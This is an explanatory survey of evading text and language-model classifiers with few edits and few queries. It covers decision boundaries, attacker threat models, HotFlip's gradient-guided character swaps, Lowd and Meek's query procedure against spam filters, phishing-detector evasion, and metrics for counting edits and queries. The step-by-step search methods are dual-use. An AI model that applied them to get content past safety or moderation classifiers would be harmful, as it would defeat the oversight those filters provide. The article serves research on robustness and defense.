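# Evading deployed language-model classifiers with few edits and few queries

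## What a text classifier does and what it means to evade one

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, toxic and acceptable, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. An LLM classifier is a language model used for this task. The term covers both the large general models behind chatbots and small models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which researchers usually train further for each task.

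Evading a classifier means changing a text so that the classifier mislabels it but a human reader still understands it the same way. In 2004, two groups of researchers showed that such texts exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). About ten years later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks that recognise images and coined the usual name for the altered inputs, adversarial examples. How much of a text someone has to change, and how many attempts it takes, depends on how the system turns the text into a label.

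### From a film review to a label

A line from the review site Rotten Tomatoes reads, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Anyone who reads English can tell that this is a bad review. A classifier has to reach that conclusion by arithmetic, so its first component, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and looks up a number for each.

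*Behind the pipeline*, a lesson from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, shows the numbers that a DistilBERT model receives for the sentence "I hate this so much!" DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and this one was trained further on film-review sentences that people had marked positive or negative. "Hate" becomes 5223 and the exclamation mark becomes 999. The sentence has six tokens, and a marker at each end brings the total to eight numbers. A word missing from the vocabulary is split into pieces, so "HuggingFace", in the lesson's other example, becomes two numbers. A misspelling that a reader barely notices can therefore give the model a quite different sequence of numbers.

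The layers of the network then turn each token into a list of 768 numbers that reflect its context, and a small final part, the head, computes one raw score per class from these numbers. For "I hate this so much!" the raw scores are 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive. The softmax formula converts them into something like probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each raw score and dividing each result by their sum.

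p(negative) = e^4.17 / (e^4.17 + e^−3.35) ≈ 0.9995

The converted scores always sum to 1, so the score for positive is about 0.0005. The label is the class with the highest score, which here is negative.

### The decision boundary

The decision boundary is where the top two scores are equal. Crossing it changes a text's label, however small the gap between those scores.

With two classes, the gap between the raw scores measures how far a text is from the decision boundary, where the two scores, and therefore the two probabilities, are equal. An attacker has to close this gap. For "I hate this so much!" it is about 7.5. The lesson's other sentence, a cheerful one about waiting for a course, scores 1.61 for positive and −1.56 for negative, a gap of about 3.2. The classifier assigns a high probability to its prediction for each sentence (99.95% and 96%), but the second gap is less than half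 the first. In general, a text near the boundary needs less change than one far from it, so a classifier that labels both correctly will still be much easier to fool on one than on the other.

The gap is measured in units of score, but an attacker edits words, and one swapped word may move the score by five and the next by nothing. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the soundtrack review as an example. Changing "film" to "films" switched the prediction of a BERT model fine-tuned on Rotten Tomatoes reviews from negative to positive. (The caption describes the flip the other way round, but the labels beside the two sentences and the plain sense of the review make negative the starting point.) The review may already have been close to the boundary, or "film" may have contributed heavily to the score. The example gives only labels,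 so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Operators can also move the boundary. Tone Check, a feature of Wikipedia's editing software, runs a classifier on new text and prompts the writer to reconsider promotional wording. *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal*, an entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia projects' public task tracker, gives an example in which the text "this is a great example of work" receives the prediction "true" with a probability of 0.882. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document Tone Check model confidence threshold configurability on mediawiki.org* explains that each language edition of Wikipedia can set the confidence it requires. With a threshold of 0.9, the sample sentence would fall just short. Where an operator uses a threshold, the boundary that matters to the writer is that threshold rather than an even split between the scores.

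### Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers

DistilBERT and the model behind Tone Check are both fine-tuned classifiers. People collect and label examples, and training adjusts the model until its labels match theirs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual procedure for safety filters, in which staff curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a written policy. The model learns to distinguish safe from unsafe content using only these examples, without the policy as an input. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but the operator has to retrain them if the policy changes.

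A prompted classifier needs none of this. The operator takes a general model, writes the task into the prompt (for instance, a request to decide whether a message is spam) and appends the text. The model writes its prediction in ordinary words, and the operator's software maps those words to a class (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, *From Insight to Exploit*, 2025). Unlike a fine-tuned classifier with a fixed set of outputs, the model can write anything, so its answer may fall outside the set of labels, as *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) points out. A decision boundary still exists where the mapped answer switches from one class to another, but there may be no visible score for how near a text is to it.

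OpenAI's release also shows that the two kinds can be combined. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models were further trained to apply policies, but they take the particular policy as part of the input, alongside the text to be judged. OpenAI recommends them where a harm is new or changing, where the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, where labelled examples are scarce, or where a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, and that running a reasoning model over everything on a platform takes a lot of time and computation.

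The division of labour in current systems follows from those costs:

- Wikipedia's Tone Check is a single fine-tuned model, which Wikimedia Phabricator describes as resting on BERT. Its purpose is to get newcomers to fix biased or promotional phrasing before experienced volunteers undo their work; according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Tone Check*, 56% of new content edits by newcomers and junior contributors contained a word from a list of such phrasing. The first editions to test it were the French, Japanese and Portuguese ones, named in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[MILESTONE] Offer Tone Check as default-on feature at partner wikis*. A later status list on Wikimedia Phabricator marks the default-on release there as done and the release to all editions as still open.
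- OpenAI runs both kinds in sequence. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small fast classifiers first pick out the content that belongs to the subject at all, and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then judges it against a detailed policy. In some recent launches this reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing.
- At the delivery company DoorDash, according to the engineer Bruna Pereira, in *SafeChat*, fast internal models filter the obvious cases among millions of daily messages and a large language model scores the ones that need nuance. The company had earlier sent everything to the large model and found it costly.

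Researchers outside these companies see the same trade-off. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues compared fine-tuned models of under 15 billion parameters with much larger prompted ones on comments from 15 Reddit communities, and the smaller models moderated better. These were ordinary comments, and accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how well either kind of model works when someone is trying to evade it.

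### Evasion as a formal condition

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to a text x, and h(x) for the class in which a human reader would put it. Start from a text that the classifier gets right, so f(x) = h(x). Evasion means finding another text x' such that

- x' is close to x,
- f(x') ≠ f(x), and
- h(x') = h(x).

Papers differ more in notation than in substance. Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, write the middle condition as T(s_adv) ≠ y, where T is the target model, s_adv the altered sentence and y the true class. Morris and colleagues split the definition into a goal for the classifier's output and a set of constraints on the edit. The goal can be untargeted, where any wrong class counts, or targeted, where the output must be one particular wrong class. With only two classes, the two kinds of goal are equivalent.

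Requiring the classifier to label the original text correctly keeps its existing errors from being counted as successful evasions. Sultana and colleagues, for example, first ran the classifier over their sample and attacked only the texts it had labelled correctly.

Under the condition on h, a flipped label counts as a success only if people would still put the new text in the old class. Without this condition evasion would be trivial, because anyone could rewrite a bad review as a good one and the label would change, as it should. Automatic methods can also change a text's meaning this way. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until the label flips, on a sentence praising a film as "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". It produced "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative,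 which is hard to call a mistake.

Many papers instead require that the *meaning* stay the same, which usually, but not always, keeps the correct class the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct class. Such cases are rare for reviews, spam and abuse, so the two conditions mostly agree there.

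Since h is a human judgement, the direct way to check it is to ask people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text* (2023) had participants classify both original and altered texts. If they are less accurate on the altered ones, a significant share of the supposed evasions is invalid. The study also measures naturalness, by whether readers suspect tampering, whether they can pick out the changed words, and how many grammatical errors the text contains. A text may keep its class and still look odd. Whether that matters depends on who will read it. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes altered versions of illegal PDFs to recipients who know about the alteration and don't mind it as long as they can read the document.

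Evading a classifier is a different problem from jailbreaking a chatbot, because the evader wants only a wrong label on a text that already exists, while the jailbreaker wants the chatbot to produce forbidden output.

### Why "close" is harder to define for text than for images

Closeness, the first of the three conditions, comes from work on images, where it has a clear meaning. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each number by an amount too small to see. A person still sees the same picture and so assigns it the same class. An attacker with full access to the model can also compute which direction to change each number. NIST notes that these gradient-based methods apply directly to images because the numbers vary continuously.

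Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, as pixel values can. There is no half-step between "film" and "films", so a calculation that points in a promising direction still has to end at an actual token. Every edit is also visible, and Morris and colleagues state that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Some papers still use the notation from image attacks. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) writes the altered text as the original plus a perturbation δ, where the plus sign means adding, removing or substituting words or characters. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), which examines an image classifier and a DistilBERT spam classifier side by side, names tokenization as a further complication and concludes that one has to measure robustness separately for each kind of data.

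"Small" must therefore mean something else for text, either few edits or unchanged meaning. A change can easily meet one definition without meeting the other. In an example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day changes the meaning with a single edit. A thorough paraphrase changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Morris and colleagues' scheme has four kinds of constraint (meaning, grammar, overlap with the original characters, and lack of suspicion), and which ones apply depends on the situation. This is reasonable, but two papers can then both report "small" changes that are quite different in kind.

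### What the attacker can see

An attacker's access to the model determines how they can search for a text that evades it. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each part of the input affects the scores. With score access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the label and a confidence score for each. With label-only access, the attacker can submit texts but sees only the labels.

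The last two are both forms of black-box access, and each submission is a query. NIST calls them score-based and decision-based settings, while other papers call them soft-label and hard-label. The similar-sounding "hard black-box" setting of Na and colleagues is stricter than label-only access, because the attacker gets no output from the target at all. Researchers study the white-box case mainly because it shows how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. A member of the public typing into a deployed service normally has black-box access, and its form depends on what the operator chooses to return.

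## What an ordinary user can see and spend

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, so access to the classifier is only one part of it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) divides threat models into goal, knowledge and capabilities. For evasion, "capabilities" is too broad, because a person may have thousands of tries but not know how to use them. Five categories work better: goal, knowledge, feedback (what comes back after each submission), budget (queries, time, money and the risk of a ban) and skill.

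### Three people facing one filter

The three people in this table are invented, but each stands for a common situation.

| | Someone with one post to get through | A spammer | A researcher with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | This post passes and readers still understand it | Enough messages pass, no matter which | Measure how many texts in a test set flip, and with how few edits |
| Knowledge | Guesses about which words trigger the filter | Experience of what passed before | Architecture, weights, often the training data |
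| Feedback | The post stays up or goes, sometimes hours later | Delivery and response rates | Scores and gradients, at once |
| Budget | A few tries, some minutes, one account worth keeping | Thousands of tries, some money, disposable accounts | Computing time, no risk of a ban |
| Skill | Knows the language and the audience | Knows filters, has software for sending variants | Can program, knows machine learning |

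What an attack success rate means depends on the attacker's goal. If a method flips the label on 5% of texts, a spammer who sends 1,000 different messages gets about 50 through and doesn't care which. Someone with a single post has a 5% chance of getting it through. Five independent tries would raise that to about 23%, but tries on the same text are rarely independent, because the label of a text far from the decision boundary is hard to flip whichever word one changes. Papers usually report an average over a test set, which is closer to the spammer's situation than to the single poster's.

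Users can get less information than label-only access would give them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The outcome reflects several layers and isn't immediate, so a user whose post disappears can't tell whether the wording or something about the account caused it. A reworded post that stays up may also have survived for an unrelated reason.

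Users can sometimes see more than the operator intended. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes how attackers evaded a spam filter from the company Proofpoint by observing the metadata it placed in emails and building a copycat model.

### HotFlip, an attack that needs the weights

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacks a neural network that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. In one example, the network assigns a story about the Soweto township's 100th birthday to World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" makes the network assign the story to Science/Technology with 95% confidence. The method finds such a swap without trying the other possible swaps.

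The attack depends on how the network receives text. Each character arrives as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot for every character in the alphabet, holding a 1 in that character's slot and 0 in all the others. Replacing *a* with *b* moves the 1 from slot *a* to slot *b*. The attacker wants the swap that most raises the loss *J*, a measure of the classifier's error equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class. Before the swap, the classifier gives the Soweto story's true class, World, a probability of 57%, so the loss is 0.56. After the swap, the probability is at most 5%, so the loss is at least 3.0.

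The search then runs as follows.

1. Run the text through the network once (a forward pass) to get the loss.
2. Run the calculation backwards once (a backward pass) to get the gradient. This gives one number for every slot at every position: the rate at which the loss would rise if the value in that slot rose.
3. For each position and each possible replacement, estimate the rise in loss as ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a), the gradient in the new character's slot minus the gradient in the old one's.
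4. Make the swap with the largest estimate and start again from the changed text.

The backward pass also computes gradients for empty slots, which represent characters that do not appear in the text. If the slot for "d" has a gradient of 0.2 and the slot for "P" at the same position has 1.7 (invented figures), the estimated gain from replacing "d" with "P" is 1.5. Every other swap can also be estimated with one subtraction. Insertions and deletions can be treated as a run of swaps, because they shift all the later characters of the word by one place.

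These are estimates because a gradient describes a tiny change, while a swap takes one slot from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The predicted best swap may therefore be mediocre. To address this, Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each swap and use a beam search, which keeps several promising partly edited texts instead of one. With *b* texts in the beam and at most *r* swaps, the search takes on the order of *br* forward and backward passes. Finding the exact loss for every possible swap would take on the order of *brL|V|* queries, where *L* is the length of the text and *|V|* is the size of the alphabet.

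A 200-character story written in an alphabet of 70 characters has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character swaps. HotFlip ranks them all with one forward and one backward pass. Finding eight swaps with a beam of ten therefore takes roughly 80 pairs of passes, while trying every swap by querying the model would take about 1.1 million queries. The attacker runs the passes on their own copy of the model, so this search sends no queries to a live service.

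With a beam of ten and a limit of 10% on changed characters, the attack made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of stories with a confidence of at least 0.9. When the confidence threshold was 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character story. The median accuracy of people classifying the stories fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% after the changes.

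Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested word swaps, using HotFlip on a classifier of film-review sentences that reads whole words. They required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words and variants of the same word. Under those rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's label for only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Full access to the weights lets an attacker find a weak point if there is one, but strict rules about meaning leave far fewer to find.

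### The same search by trial

A person without the weights can't compute the gradient, so they have to submit texts to find out which edits help. With score access, each query measures the effect of one edit exactly, which is more accurate than HotFlip's estimate but covers only one of 13,800 edits. With label-only access, most queries reveal very little, because the classifier returns "negative" whether a swap brings a bad review three-quarters of the way to the boundary or pushes it further away.

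Ebrahimi and colleagues included such an opponent for comparison, a black-box attacker who submits random character changes and keeps the ones that help. The gradient-based attack succeeded more often. But a random attacker is a poor model of a person. Someone who reads "I hate this so much!" will guess, without using any queries, that "hate" matters more than "so" and try changing it first. Knowing the language replaces some of the information the gradient provides. How much depends on the person's skill, so skill needs its own row in the table.

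### What attackers in the field do

Apruzzese and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2022, argue that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore ignored much of the academic work. The idea came from a seminar that July, where industry participants kept observing that "real attackers guess". The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. This is weak evidence, because people seldom file an incident report when a filter is evaded, and when they do, they seldom record how the attacker chose the edit.

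Their case study of a phishing detector is stronger. A security company supplied data from a deep-learning system in daily use that looks for pages imitating known brands. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. For 100 pages, two researchers tried to infer what the attacker had done to get past the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the tally. The most common change was to the styling of the company's name, on 25 pages, followed by a blurry logo on 23 and cropping on 20. The eleven categories add up to 147 because one page could show several changes. Anyone with basic image software could have made most of them.

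But as Yuan and colleagues point out, only the attackers could confirm that they made these changes to evade detection. A blurry logo, for example, might be a careless copy. They also note that without access to the detector, one can't check whether a given change caused the miss.

It is also debatable whether these pages evaded the detector. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) calls the 9,000 pages "evasions", while the slides of Apruzzese and colleagues label them "uncertain". The paper's description of a commercial detector of this kind explains the difference. The detector treats a page as phishing if its confidence that the page is phishing is high, and as harmless if that confidence is low. It queues everything in between for a human analyst. Pages in the queue were not blocked immediately, and users could see them. This may have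 been enough for the attackers' purposes, even though the detector had not classified the pages as harmless.

The 2021 MLSEC contest provides a count of queries, which the phishing pages can't. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the organisers gave entrants ten artificial phishing pages and seven models of increasing difficulty, making 70 pairings. An entrant earned a point for each pairing in which the edited page still looked exactly the same in a browser and the model gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Ties went to the entrant who had used fewer queries. Nine entrants took part over six weeks, and four scored all 70 points.

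| Final rank | Points | Queries | Queries per pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 | 143 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 | 1,575 |

The winner used 320 queries, including the 70 needed to submit a complete solution. CUJO AI's testers, who knew something about the system's internals, had needed about 5,000. The entrant who made by far the most queries came last.

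Apruzzese and colleagues add that the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their expertise, and that the third-placed team was the first of all to submit, with the winner submitting later. The winning team, from the security company Kaspersky, joined when the leader already had full marks with 343 queries. It therefore had to limit its own queries, which ruled out the standard attack methods. It saved queries by spending more time thinking, which a query count doesn't measure.

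These results don't transfer directly to someone with a blocked post. The contest models read the code of web pages, which entrants could rewrite freely as long as the page looked the same, so the results don't show whether small edits would work. Entrants also didn't risk a ban. As the organisers expected, a trick that works on one page will often work on all ten, so the figure of 4.6 queries per pairing spreads the work of finding a method over many uses. The first success may have taken a large part of the 320 queries.

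Later field evidence points the same way but doesn't settle the matter. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) includes a manual analysis of 6,000 phishing pages that detectors missed, and many of the attackers' strategies were again relatively simple. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They describe the evasion as sophisticated, but the technique they had to overcome was cloaking, which hides a page from automated inspection and doesn't require crossing a classifier's decision boundary. Their sample also contains only messages that recipients noticed and reported.

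For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is better evidence that the claim still circulates than that anyone has rechecked it. Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful in their slides than in their paper's title. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they conclude in the slides that they can't prove it yet.

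### Whether the edit has to be invisible

Many of the 100 phishing pages had changes that an attentive person would notice. Much academic work would rule out such changes. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) states the usual requirement that an attack be imperceptible, and adds that researchers enforce it through automatic proxies because asking people is slow and expensive. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen et al., 2022) argues against the requirement because someone evading a real filter doesn't need to hide the attempt.

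Whether an edit must also look normal to people depends on the attacker's goal. Friends reading a blocked post may not mind that it looks odd, like the recipients of the altered PDFs, but a phisher has to deceive the reader as well as the filter. Yuan and colleagues' main criticism of technical papers on phishing is that most stop once the detector has failed, without checking whether people are still fooled. In their own tests, participants noticed added typos significantly more often than other changes, such as a replaced background. They also caught the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, so those attackers lost some victims by getting past the filter.

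Every evader's edits must preserve the text's meaning, but only some evaders also need their edits to go unnoticed. A study that imposes both requirements on everyone will overstate how hard evasion is for someone trying to get a single post past a classifier.

### How much access operators give

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what an outsider could access in their systems. For 4.1% of respondents, an outsider had the model and could submit inputs, which is what white-box evasion requires. The share rose to 34.6% when the outsider did not need to have the model. For 7.4%, outsiders could submit inputs but saw no output.

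They also asked how many queries an outsider could make and set the answers beside the needs of 11 published black-box attacks.

| Queries | Respondents whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Most of the attacks need a number of queries in one of the ranges that respondents reported least often. Systems tended to allow either unlimited queries or none. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would fit about 24% of the systems, nearly two-thirds of which have no limit. For the others, the useful research would be on attacks that need a few dozen queries or none.

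The survey covers every kind of AI system, from medical software to cars, and an unknown fraction of them are text classifiers. Prompted classifiers are probably scarce, because the team didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The figures also measure what access outsiders had, not whether an attack would succeed. Grosse and colleagues call the 4.1% "vulnerable", but nobody attacked the models. Still, the gap between 4.1% and 34.6% is large enough that the number of systems a result applies to depends heavily on the choice of threat model.

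### When an attack pays

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker picks the route to the objective that takes the least money and labour, but researchers have rarely measured either. Apruzzese and colleagues classed 88 of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 as being about attacks on machine learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none counted human labour. Papers on attacks reported the number of queries instead.

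Raff and colleagues do the arithmetic for the other side and ask when it pays an operator to make a model robust, that is, hard to fool. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and *c_n* and *c_a* the costs of an ordinary error and of a successful attack. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. The two models then cost the same when

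c_a · p · (A − z) = c_n · (1 − p) · z.

The left side is the damage from attacks that the robust model stops, and the right side is the damage from the extra mistakes it makes on everyone else. (The simplified general formula in the paper drops a *z*, so this version is derived from the paper's first equation.) If both kinds of error do equal damage, the condition simplifies to z = A · p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model's accuracy must stay above 94.05% for it to be worth using. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, the robust model's accuracy can fall to about 86.3%. Neither figure accounts for training, which Raff and colleagues say takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation for a robust model.

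The result is very sensitive to *p*, which few operators know. Raff and colleagues use their own judgement to estimate rough values for an average company. They rate white-box evasion impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, a person who can secretly alter a medical scan to fool a classifier could alter the patient's record instead. They rate black-box evasion realistic because it needs only the ability to submit inputs and see results. They also cite tests in realistic settings where attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

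This still doesn't show when evasion is worth the effort. Someone with one post gains little, and half an hour of rewording or the loss of an old account may outweigh that gain. A spammer spreads the effort of finding a working variant over every copy sent. That difference would remain even if both needed the same number of queries. Raff and colleagues' case studies can't answer this question because they exclude any documented case in which people did the work by hand.

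### Testing for the worst case

Few attackers have the weights, but researchers test with them partly because weak attacks make weak classifiers look strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Some of them seemed to work because they spoiled the gradients that standard attacks rely on, and better-designed attacks got round seven of the nine. Researchers also test with the weights because a defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

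Keeping a model secret is also a weak defense. Raff and colleagues would take white-box attacks seriously in two cases: when someone has broken in and stolen the model or its data, and when the product runs on customers' own machines. Cylance's antivirus product ran on customers' machines, and outsiders worked out from it how to make malicious files pass. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 7.7% of respondents said that their model was public, and nearly half took a third party's model and trained it further. Further training changes the weights, so an attacker who downloads the same starting model has a closely related model rather than an exact copy of the target.

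White-box attacks can help an operator train a more resistant classifier, even if the operator never expects to face one. HotFlip, for example, generates altered texts fast enough to use in training. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added these texts to the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on random character changes instead lowered it only to 95.63%.

Critics reply that none of this measures what ordinary attackers do. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that researchers commonly call a network robust if it still labels a certain share of altered test texts or images correctly, and that how this relates to deployed systems remains unclear. Apruzzese and colleagues ask for threat models that describe the whole system and include human effort. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge,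 because such attackers are more common. On that view, an operator who judges everyday risk by HotFlip's 98% would spend money on the wrong threat.

Both sides are right about different quantities. A white-box attack that flips a text's classification by changing eight characters proves that eight are enough. Someone without the weights could make the same changes but may never find them, and the white-box result doesn't show how many tries that would take. A failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe, as the seven broken defences showed, so the "worst case" is only the worst that anyone has found so far. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection by testing attackers both with and without gradients. It assumes that an attacker without gradients runs the same search but picks candidate changes at random, so the two attackers differ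 in how many candidates they must try.

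## Counting edits and queries

Spam researchers were the first to formally study how many tries it takes to get past a filter. Earlier work had assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) instead assumed a spammer who has a spam message that the filter blocks, an ordinary email that it lets through, and a test account that shows which further messages arrive. With this label-only access, the spammer must find a disguised version of the spam that passes with close to the fewest possible changes, without sending an unreasonable number of test messages.

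### Evasion as a cost problem

Lowd and Meek describe a message as a list of ones and zeros, where x_i is 1 if word *i* appears in it. If x^a is the message the spammer would most like to send, the cost of sending some other message x is

a(x) = Σ a_i · |x_i − x_i^a|,

where a_i is the harm done by changing word *i*. Removing the product's name, for example, costs more than removing most other words. In the simplest case every a_i is 1, and the cost is the number of words the spammer adds or disguises.

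The filters in the study are linear. Each word has a weight, and a filter marks a message as spam if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. The spammer doesn't know the weights.

1. Start from the ordinary email and treat every word in which it differs from the ideal spam as a change.
2. Undo the changes one at a time, and leave each one undone if the message still passes.
3. Try to replace two of the remaining changes with a single different one, and keep the exchange if the message still passes.
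4. Repeat until neither step helps.

Lowd and Meek prove that this procedure ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of queries grows only as a fixed power of the number of words. If there were a solution with fewer than half as many changes, its most useful change would have to lower the spam score by more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so step 3 could still make an exchange.

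The spammer can evade the filter without learning all of it, which would be much harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

To measure how much effort this takes in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of linear filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled. They then ran an optimised version of the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

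| Filter | Words the spammer may try | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common words | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 9,000 |

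More than half of the solutions were within 17% of the minimum number of edits, and none was more than 50% above it. A longer word list reduces the number of edits but increases the number of queries. Against the naive Bayes filter, using the full dictionary instead of the list of common words saved 11 word edits but took about ten times as many queries. Few edits and few queries are therefore separate goals, and a method can achieve one while falling far short of the other.

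Lowd and Meek designed the search to be easy to analyse, and they say that domain knowledge can considerably reduce the number of queries. Their medians exclude the runs in which the search never started, which were 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Results in later work also depend heavily on whether failures are counted.

### Measuring the edit

Take a text x of *n* words and an altered version x'. Three measures of the difference are in common use.

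- **Words changed**, *w*, is the number of positions at which x' has a different word from x. An inserted or deleted word also counts as one.
- **Perturbation rate** is *w / n*.
- **Character edit distance**, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn x into x'.

A program finds the edit distance by building it up from shorter pieces. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first *i* characters of one text and the first *j* of the other, then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and

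D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where *c* is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if they don't.

The measures can disagree about the same edit. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, includes three altered versions of the sentence "the acting is amateurish". A classifier labelled the original negative with 63.7% confidence and all three altered versions positive.

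| Replacement for "amateurish" | Words changed | Perturbation rate | Character edit distance | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amateirish | 1 | 25% | 1 | 82.1% |
| aateurish | 1 | 25% | 1 | 91.2% |
| enthusiastic | 1 | 25% | 9 | 62.3% |

The three edits change the same number of words, but "enthusiastic" turns the complaint into praise, so the new label is correct. The edit distance is larger for this edit than for the two typos, but a small edit can also change the meaning, as when replacing one character turns "now" into "not". Another problem with the perturbation rate is that it depends on text length. One changed word is 25% of this sentence and 0.5% of a 200-word review.

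Averages of these measures usually cover only the texts that flipped, because a failed search has no final edit to measure. An attack that flips only texts near the decision boundary will therefore have a very small average edit. Asthana and colleagues found only a weak relation between how much of a text an attack changes and how often it succeeds. DeepWordBug, which makes character-level changes, altered about 20% of the words on average and produced more successes than any of the other eleven attacks.

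### Averaging the queries

Suppose an attacker tries *N* texts, spends q_i queries on text *i*, and flips *S* of them. The attack success rate is S / N. The queries can then be averaged in several ways:

- mean over all texts = (sum of all q_i) / N
- mean over successes = (sum of q_i for the flipped texts) / S
- queries per success = (sum of all q_i) / S, which equals the mean over all texts divided by the success rate

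In an invented example, an attack has a budget of 500 queries for each of ten texts. The classifier's label flips for five texts, after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 queries, and the other five use up their budgets without flipping. The same attack can therefore be reported as averaging 60 queries over the successful texts, 280 over all texts, or 560 per success when queries spent on failures are included.

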